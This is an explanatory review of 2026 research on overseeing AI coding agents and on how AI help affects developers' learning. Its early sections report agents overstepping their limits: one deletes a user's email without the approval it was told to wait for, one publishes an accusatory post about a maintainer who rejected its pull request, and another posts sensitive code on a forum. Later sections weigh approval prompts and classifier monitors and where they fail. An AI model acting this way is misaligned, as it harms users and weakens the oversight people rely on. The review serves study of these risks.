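Developers can dismiss a badly timed message, but they may not be able to reverse an action they never authorised. People also seem to judge the two differently. Oh and colleagues gave 30 people scenarios with a proactive assistant. Participants would accept imperfect work that the assistant did while they were away. But a single action beyond what they had allowed sharply reduced their trust, even if the result was correct, and later good behaviour didn't necessarily restore it.

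In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, said an agent had begun deleting email from Yue's inbox. Yue had told the agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to save space and dropped the instruction to wait.

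*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, would class this as an unfollowed constraint, where an agent doesn't follow a rule that someone set before it ran. Its other categories include unrequested actions, where an agent is asked for information but takes an action with consequences, and task overreach, where it acts on people or matters outside the request. In one case of overreach, the maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's pull request because AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

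In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how readily agents overstep. They define each task by the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and a list of actions the instruction doesn't authorize. They count a run as overstepping if the agent takes any action on the list, even a harmless one.

For example, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent reports the correct fix, so a test of task completion would record a success. But the agent has also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

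Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 tasks in ten areas, including software, finance and healthcare. They ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

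Being able to do a task did little to keep agents from overstepping. They overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and more reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text to mislead them (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands but pay less attention to everyday situations that can lead an agent to do a little extra.

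Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built their tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. The rate could also be too low in some respects, because it counts only the actions listed for each task, and the five-minute limit on each run excludes long jobs.

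The result also depends on how clearly the user stated the limit. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether agents ask before acting when a policy requires it. With the policy written in plain language, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted none of the actions that needed permission and still completed 95% of the permitted ones. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, the same model overstepped in 16% to 25% of runs. The tests differ in several ways, but a likely explanation is that models follow an explicit rule well when a decision plainly falls under it, and do worse when they must work out partway through a job that "consult the forum" doesn't include posting there. Greene's manager relies on employees to make this kind of inference.

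Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area. But they counted any question, even one unrelated to the limit, so the result doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. The simulated user was also a nearly perfect overseer, refusing forbidden actions whenever the agent proposed them. Real users who approve such actions by mistake would benefit less from being consulted.

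### Limits that exist only as instructions

A language model receives the user's instruction in the same stream of text as files, error messages, other people's emails and its own earlier steps. The instruction makes some actions less likely, but it doesn't block any. If the agent's account has permission to delete email, the agent can do so without approval even if the user told it to wait.

A limit can therefore fail in several ways. The software can drop the instruction from the text, as happened with Yue's inbox. The user may never have stated the limit, as with the forum reply. The agent can also read an instruction as giving it more permission than anyone intended. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had done this with routine instructions.

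An agent can read a rule and still break it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, and includes a document explaining when they must get consent. Agents opened the document in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still included a breach of permission, such as scheduling care the patient hadn't agreed to. The rate was 39% in runs where the agent hadn't read it. The document's effect could be smaller than this ten-point difference, because careful agents may be more likely to read it.

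An agent has more chances to break a rule on a long job. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule at each step, regardless of what it did before. It then has a 24% chance of breaking the rule at least once over 56 steps, and a 33% chance over 80. In *BABA-Bench*, runs that achieved everything required typically took 56 steps when they kept the rules and 80 when they broke them. The constant risk is an assumption, and length explains only part of the difference between the two groups. When the same model attempted the same task, its rule-breaking runs were only six steps longer on average, so harder tasks probably account for much of the 24-step gap. If the system withholds the permission needed to break the rule, the chance is zero at every step, provided the block has no gaps.

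*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes what happened when Weber, working alone, moved a limit from an instruction to the system. Weber used a coding assistant to build an application for grading university exams and wrote no code by hand. Each change was supposed to start from a written specification and come with tests. On the fifth day, Weber added a rule that every change had to go through a pull request, but nothing in the software enforced it.

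That same day, the assistant went past the checkpoint, proposing, editing and committing changes over many steps in a single turn. Only five of the day's 39 code commits had a specification, and eight revisions of the user interface had no test. Weber could see the problem only afterwards, in the record, because no single step looked like a violation. Weber and colleagues contrast this with older autocomplete tools, where the programmer handled every change and oversight took no extra effort.

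On the sixth day, Weber added a guard that stopped the assistant from writing directly to the main version of the code. After that, 26 of 27 code changes came with a test and 22 with a specification. The guard only required changes to go through a pull request, so it can't fully explain the other improvements. Weber had also just learned that the assistant needed watching. Weber and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal and note that the recovery had setbacks.

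The grading application required a person to accept or change every score the AI proposed. Weber built that limit into the software from the beginning but left the equivalent limit on the coding assistant as a convention.

The guard could not prevent another mistake that day. Weber had suggested moving the scoring rules, which the program repeated on every screen, into one shared place. The assistant advised against it as unnecessary, and Weber agreed. When Weber added a second grading method that afternoon, the copies of the rules no longer matched, and about 15 screens showed wrong or empty results. The assistant had stayed within its authority, and Weber had made the decision.

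## Do people check what they approve?

Weber considered the assistant's advice before agreeing with it. Developers also approve many smaller actions, such as running a command, and probably think far less about most of them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%.

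Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, takes this as a sign that many users click "approve" by reflex. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews potentially risky actions in place of the user, whereas full auto-approve lets every action run unchecked.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A user who approves 97% of the requests rejects 30, but we can't tell from the approval rate how many of those 30 are harmful.

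| User | Harmful requests rejected (of 20) | Harmless requests rejected (of 980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 20 | 10 | 97% |
| Rejects at random | 0.6 on average | 29.4 on average | 97% |
| Catches nothing | 0 | 30 | 97% |

A perfect overseer would approve 98% of these requests, so a high approval rate isn't a bad sign in itself. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, or that the agent made fewer requests that should have been rejected.

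Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and a user may reject one to change a detail. Attentive users would also reject plans more often than commands if plans needed changing more often.

Only audits or planted requests, as described earlier, can reliably distinguish attentive approval from habit. Behaviour gives weaker clues. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest tracking whether people take longer over more complex work, disagree with the agent less as they tire, and look for more information when the stakes rise. A user who approves a file listing and a database deletion in one second each probably isn't reading either request. A long pause is harder to interpret, since the user may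 have stepped away. The paper also warns that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that measures like these tend to stop working once they become targets.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers how closely they check the code an agent writes and the actions it proposes. The researchers recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants.

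The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, apparently from bots or otherwise unusable, then 251 that took less than 13 minutes. Very short times can indicate careless answers, and completion times for submissions from social media and referrals split into a faster and a slower group at about 13 minutes. A manual review removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". All 251 fast submissions came from social media and referrals, so the cut-off greatly affected that part of the sample. It removed no Prolific participants, and the main results were in the same direction among them.

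About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 developers, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance, so how carefully developers review code seems to be a poor predictor of how carefully they review actions.

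Reviewing code can't reveal everything an agent did while writing it. An agent could read a password file, send its contents to an outside service, and then open a pull request that correctly fixes the sales tax calculation.

But the 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often skipped close review for even one of the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about. For single types, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, because familiar, low-risk actions don't all need close review.

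Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found signs that practitioners ration their attention in this way. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (some chose more than one answer). Yet 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

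Other results in Wu and colleagues' survey are harder to explain as sensible rationing of review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely, and they didn't make up for it with more safeguards. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and grow tired of prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

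### Tests with known answers

People may not remember or admit how carelessly they approve things, so experiments are more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

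Testers got worse at catching dangerous commands over long sessions, from about 17% caught early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, they missed about 83%, so tiredness during the session can't be the main explanation. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" before the session began.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. And Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands, so the test covers only one of the two kinds of overseer error, missing harmful commands. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the harmful commands. Even if developers caught five times that share in their own projects, they would catch fewer than the classifier. In the earlier example, where a perfect overseer's veto was worth 6, an overseer who missed 86% of harmful actions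 would add at most 0.8.

Clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to catch, though, than actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them. In an example from Anthropic's earlier post, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, or separate lines of development. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions like this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic conceded in that post that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

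Few users may be that careful, and many don't see the prompts at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

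Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They saw plain descriptions of what each action would do, whereas a developer often sees only a command.

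Yan's results also show that approving something outside the task isn't always a lapse. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it, perhaps because they liked the idea. Participants blocked the other six actions 68% of the time.

### What the prompt shows

The wording of an approval prompt can hide information that a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. The paper gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In about 80 reports, some of which may be among those 31, users had let the agent act without prompts.

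Even a clear description of the next action may not be enough for a person to check it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that must send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

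Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
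| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The separate approval rates for harmful and harmless requests show that people became better at telling the two apart, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. The overall approval rate alone would suggest only that they became stricter. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance.

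### Why checking fades

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has usually worked well. It differs from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they face too many requests. A developer can become complacent even about an agent that never asks for approval.

Complacency is partly reasonable. If fifty checks have found nothing wrong, the next one probably won't either, and the developer has other work to do. But a serious mistake can look just like the fifty successes before it.

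Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debate, recently helped test how well people notice such mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), she and her coauthors had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

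In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory tests, but often their extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, then noticing that the balance wasn't zero. Other participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

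Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Time spent was therefore a better sign of effective checking than confidence, although participants must have spent some of the extra minutes on the repair.

People may check more carefully after a visible failure but relax again after a single success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because the second group had six people.

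### Watching instead of approving

Developers can also oversee an agent "on the loop", stepping in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many users shift towards this approach as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

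Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, not a loss of interest in overseeing it. That is plausible, because a user who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. But Anthropic also lists other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may approve each action only because that was the default at the time. The interruption rate would also rise if people who used to redirect the agent by rejecting its requests now had to interrupt it instead.

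More interruptions also don't mean that people catch more harmful actions. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People who watch an agent seem to spend more effort steering it than guarding against danger.

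Watching an agent works well for catching mistakes that develop slowly. If it spends ten minutes on an unsuitable design, a developer has time to notice and discard the work. But deleting a database may take a second, so the only human check that can prevent it is approval beforehand. Yue was watching when the agent began deleting email, and still had to run to the computer.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. Claude classified each action without seeing the rest of the session, so the estimate may be wrong.

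Developers seem to understand what overseeing agents requires. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy and coded 175 answers. Most (66%) wanted agents to work more reliably, but 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits such as restricted permissions, and 19% wanted to be able to undo or contain its mistakes. In all, 59% mentioned at least one of the last three. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure". Current practice lags behind these wishes, as only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

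### Fewer prompts or better overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi criticize how companies design coding agents, but they agree with Anthropic that constant prompts wear people out and that an agent should be able to do routine work without asking. They also agree that neither the law nor the software should require approval for every command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend letting an agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

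They do disagree about what should replace the prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi support automatic checks of properties that don't require judgement, but auto mode's classifier has to judge whether the user's words authorised an action, as in the example of the old branches. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user may therefore never consider some of the decisions that most need human judgement.

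They also disagree about interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents it as a benefit that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want to add some interruptions at important moments. For example, the software could ask users to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or ask what evidence would change their minds. They argue that people who rarely have to think about the work gradually lose the ability to oversee it. Anthropic's test can't address this concern, because it measured what people caught in a single session.

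One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. Their argument is reasonable, but their position paper doesn't test whether their proposals help people who oversee coding agents.

Sources also disagree about what an approval means. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in the use of auto-approve reflects growing trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi worry about a feedback loop that could arise if developers treat approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate agents, though they have not observed one. A tired user might approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. Training would then favour such summaries, which would make it easier for the next user to approve without thinking. Salerno and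 colleagues similarly warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

Anthropic treats the 13.6% figure as a reason to give the job to a classifier, but a critic could read it as evidence that current prompts badly support the people who read them. Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives the critic some support, since better prompts more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. But people still approved 24% of them, and each decision took twice as long, at 33 seconds. A hundred such prompts would take 55 minutes, so they are practical only if there are few of them.

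Anthropic's classifier could, in principle, leave people few requests to review. In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose it flagged 89% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the latter being the rate on real traffic in Anthropic's earlier post. A person would then see about 22 requests, 18 of them harmful, and two harmful ones would go through unseen.

This arrangement would help only if people paid more attention to the remaining requests, and Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. A third group wrote their own rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of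 the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, and the session took only about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to build up. A better test would vary the number of prompts over several weeks of real work, with a few harmless imitations of dangerous requests planted in each group.

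## Do developers still learn and understand when an agent writes the code?

Reviewers usually need some understanding of the surrounding code to judge a change, and even a well-designed prompt can't supply all of it. Developers used to get much of that understanding by writing the code themselves. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether people still get it when an AI writes the code.

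### Finishing, understanding and learning

The experiments measure whether developers finish the task, understand their own code and gain a skill, three outcomes that are easy to confuse. For example, the developer whose agent repaired the double sales tax has finished the task if the checkout page now charges the right amount. They understand their own code if they can explain where the second charge came from and predict what would happen if someone moved the tax calculation. They have gained a skill if they can later trace a similar fault, without the agent, in a program they have never seen.

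*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review, builds on an older distinction in psychology between performance, which is how well people do while they practise, and learning, which is what remains after a delay and in new conditions. The two can move in opposite directions. Practice that feels harder because people have to remember things and correct their own mistakes often produces more durable learning. A tool that makes practice easier could therefore improve people's work while reducing what they learn from it.

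To measure learning well, researchers have to take the AI tool away, wait, and then give people a problem they haven't practised. None of the new coding experiments described below does all three.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers use Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none had used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts something slow, such as a download, and does other work while it waits. In the first task, developers wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote code that fetched records and handled missing ones.

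Half of the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Both groups could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores.

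In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, and the result runs against the company's commercial interest. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI, though it is often quoted as "17% lower". The paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. The standardised difference (d) was 0.738, so the gap was about three-quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 1% of the time.

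Developers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. All 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it didn't. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI saved significant time, but some of those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for the main study. The lack of a time saving therefore depends partly on how they designed the tasks, and it is weak evidence about routine work.

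Shen and Tamkin think the developers with AI scored lower because they met fewer errors, a median of one compared with three for those without AI. Some of the errors were instructive. For example, Python warns when a program creates an asynchronous operation but never waits for it to finish, and a developer who wants to get rid of the warning has to learn how such operations work. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which fits this explanation, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. Typing the code seems to matter less, since developers who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

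The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, Trio. A quiz straight after the tasks showed that developers with AI knew less about Trio, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have caught up after a month of using it at work, when they would also have had more reason to learn it.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study worked only through a chat window. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a coding agent that edited people's files. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

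Half of the students used the agent, which showed its edits for them to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Balepur and colleagues didn't include a group without AI, partly because people in such groups tend to cheat. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

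After building the game, each student answered 12 questions that a language model had written about that student's code. Some questions were about which functions or other elements the code contained. Others were about what a piece of code was for, or how the website would change if someone altered it. Students then had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this part.

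Students with the agent built the game faster and met more of its requirements, but did much worse on the questions (d > 0.80). They did worse on three of the four question types. The exception was predicting the effect of a change, which may be the type most like real maintenance work.

The agent group did slightly better at adding features, but its members started from more complete games. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each student's first version, they found that the agent group did worse. They conclude that the agent gave students better code to start from but left them less able to work with it.

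That conclusion is plausible, but the adjustment is weaker evidence than the raw comparison because the agent had improved the first versions. If a student with the agent and a student with the chatbot produced equally good games, the chatbot student probably had more skill to begin with, and would be expected to do better at the next task too. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for a background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions measure skill only roughly. The agent group also had to switch to the chatbot after a five-minute warm-up, while the other students had already been using it. So the experiment gives good evidence that students understood less of the code the agent wrote, but much weaker evidence that this made the next task harder.

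Beginners who used the agent submitted games about as good as those of more knowledgeable students, but understood their games less well. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished games couldn't have told the two groups apart. Students who used the agent seemed to notice this, since they reported weaker understanding, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave students 30 minutes to solve three short C programming problems. The analysis covers 29 students who used ChatGPT and 26 who used Google with its AI features switched off. After working on the problems, students answered ten questions about them without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

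| Average result | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Recall straight afterwards | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Time spent on the problems | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The ChatGPT users already recalled less at the end of the session, and the gap barely changed over two days. They showed no sign of forgetting faster, so they had probably taken in less to begin with. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

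Forgetting a line of code does little harm in itself, because a developer can open the file. The ten questions covered general programming concepts and details of the student's own solution, but none required writing a new program, so the study measures memory and understanding more than skill. The ChatGPT users also spent a third less time on the problems, which may be why they remembered less. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time because ChatGPT itself had shortened it, so any learning lost by finishing early is part of ChatGPT's effect.

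### When the help stops

Someone who is used to an assistant may also try less hard without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, none of which involved programming. Participants solved a series of problems either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers, so they could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

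| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying answers. In total, exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, which left more weak participants among the AI users. For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI appeared and used those scores instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

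Fan gives a standardised difference of about 0.42 for Liu and colleagues' work as a whole, which matches the result of their smallest experiment. Their second experiment, which was the largest and fixed the flaw in the first, found a difference of 0.20.

The drop in unaided performance is therefore fairly well supported, but it may be small. The evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent, because it depends on the first and third experiments. Participants also received the same payment however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping some. A developer restoring a broken website during an AI outage would have much more reason to persist. Because the test came immediately, the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

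### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. The others could use the web but not AI.

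Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations. An earlier version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, published in July, reported 0.27.

A week later, again without AI, the gain was smaller and less certain, at 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.068). Students who had used AI also wrote somewhat better essays in the second session, when nobody had help, so they hadn't merely handed in the AI's writing the first time.

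Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test, for example by consulting other sources. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted this, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating can't directly explain the later result.

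Other research supports this finding. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of the tools in this literature were designed for teaching, which coding agents usually aren't.

There is also contrary evidence from programming. Bergh and Vassar describe an early experiment with beginners learning Python, in which AI improved their code but had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later. Balepur and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that AI harms learning, which doesn't fit Bergh and Vassar's description of the results.

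In a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, some described learning new skills with AI, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them (Choudhuri, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*). But developers who do new work with AI may not be able to do it alone, and people are poor judges of what they have learned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI raised students' test scores without changing how much they thought they knew.

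### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because AI can change how long people spend on a task as well as how much they learn per minute. Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent the same time on average, but the students with AI shifted some of theirs from writing to reading and searching. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users finished early and stopped. Time can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups also took about the same time and the developers with AI still learned less.

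Participants also had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat $150 and told them to finish as quickly as possible. The developers knew a quiz would follow but earned nothing extra for doing well on it. Balepur and colleagues didn't tell participants that there would be questions later. Most paid programming is closer to the last two studies, because employers reward finished work.

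The most important difference may be what the AI replaced. A student who lets AI draft an essay about carbon capture can still spend the time reading about carbon capture, which is what the test covers. But programmers get much of their practice by writing code and fixing its errors. On this view, AI harms learning when it does the part of the work that people learn from.

Fan describes an experiment with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students that supports this view. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did even better on the practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam. Since the researchers assigned the versions at random, the difference in exam results between the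 two GPT-4 groups probably came from how the model helped.

### People chose how to use the AI

Several of the papers also compare people who used the same AI in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers with AI and sorted 24 of these developers into six patterns of use. Developers without AI averaged 67%.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
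|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
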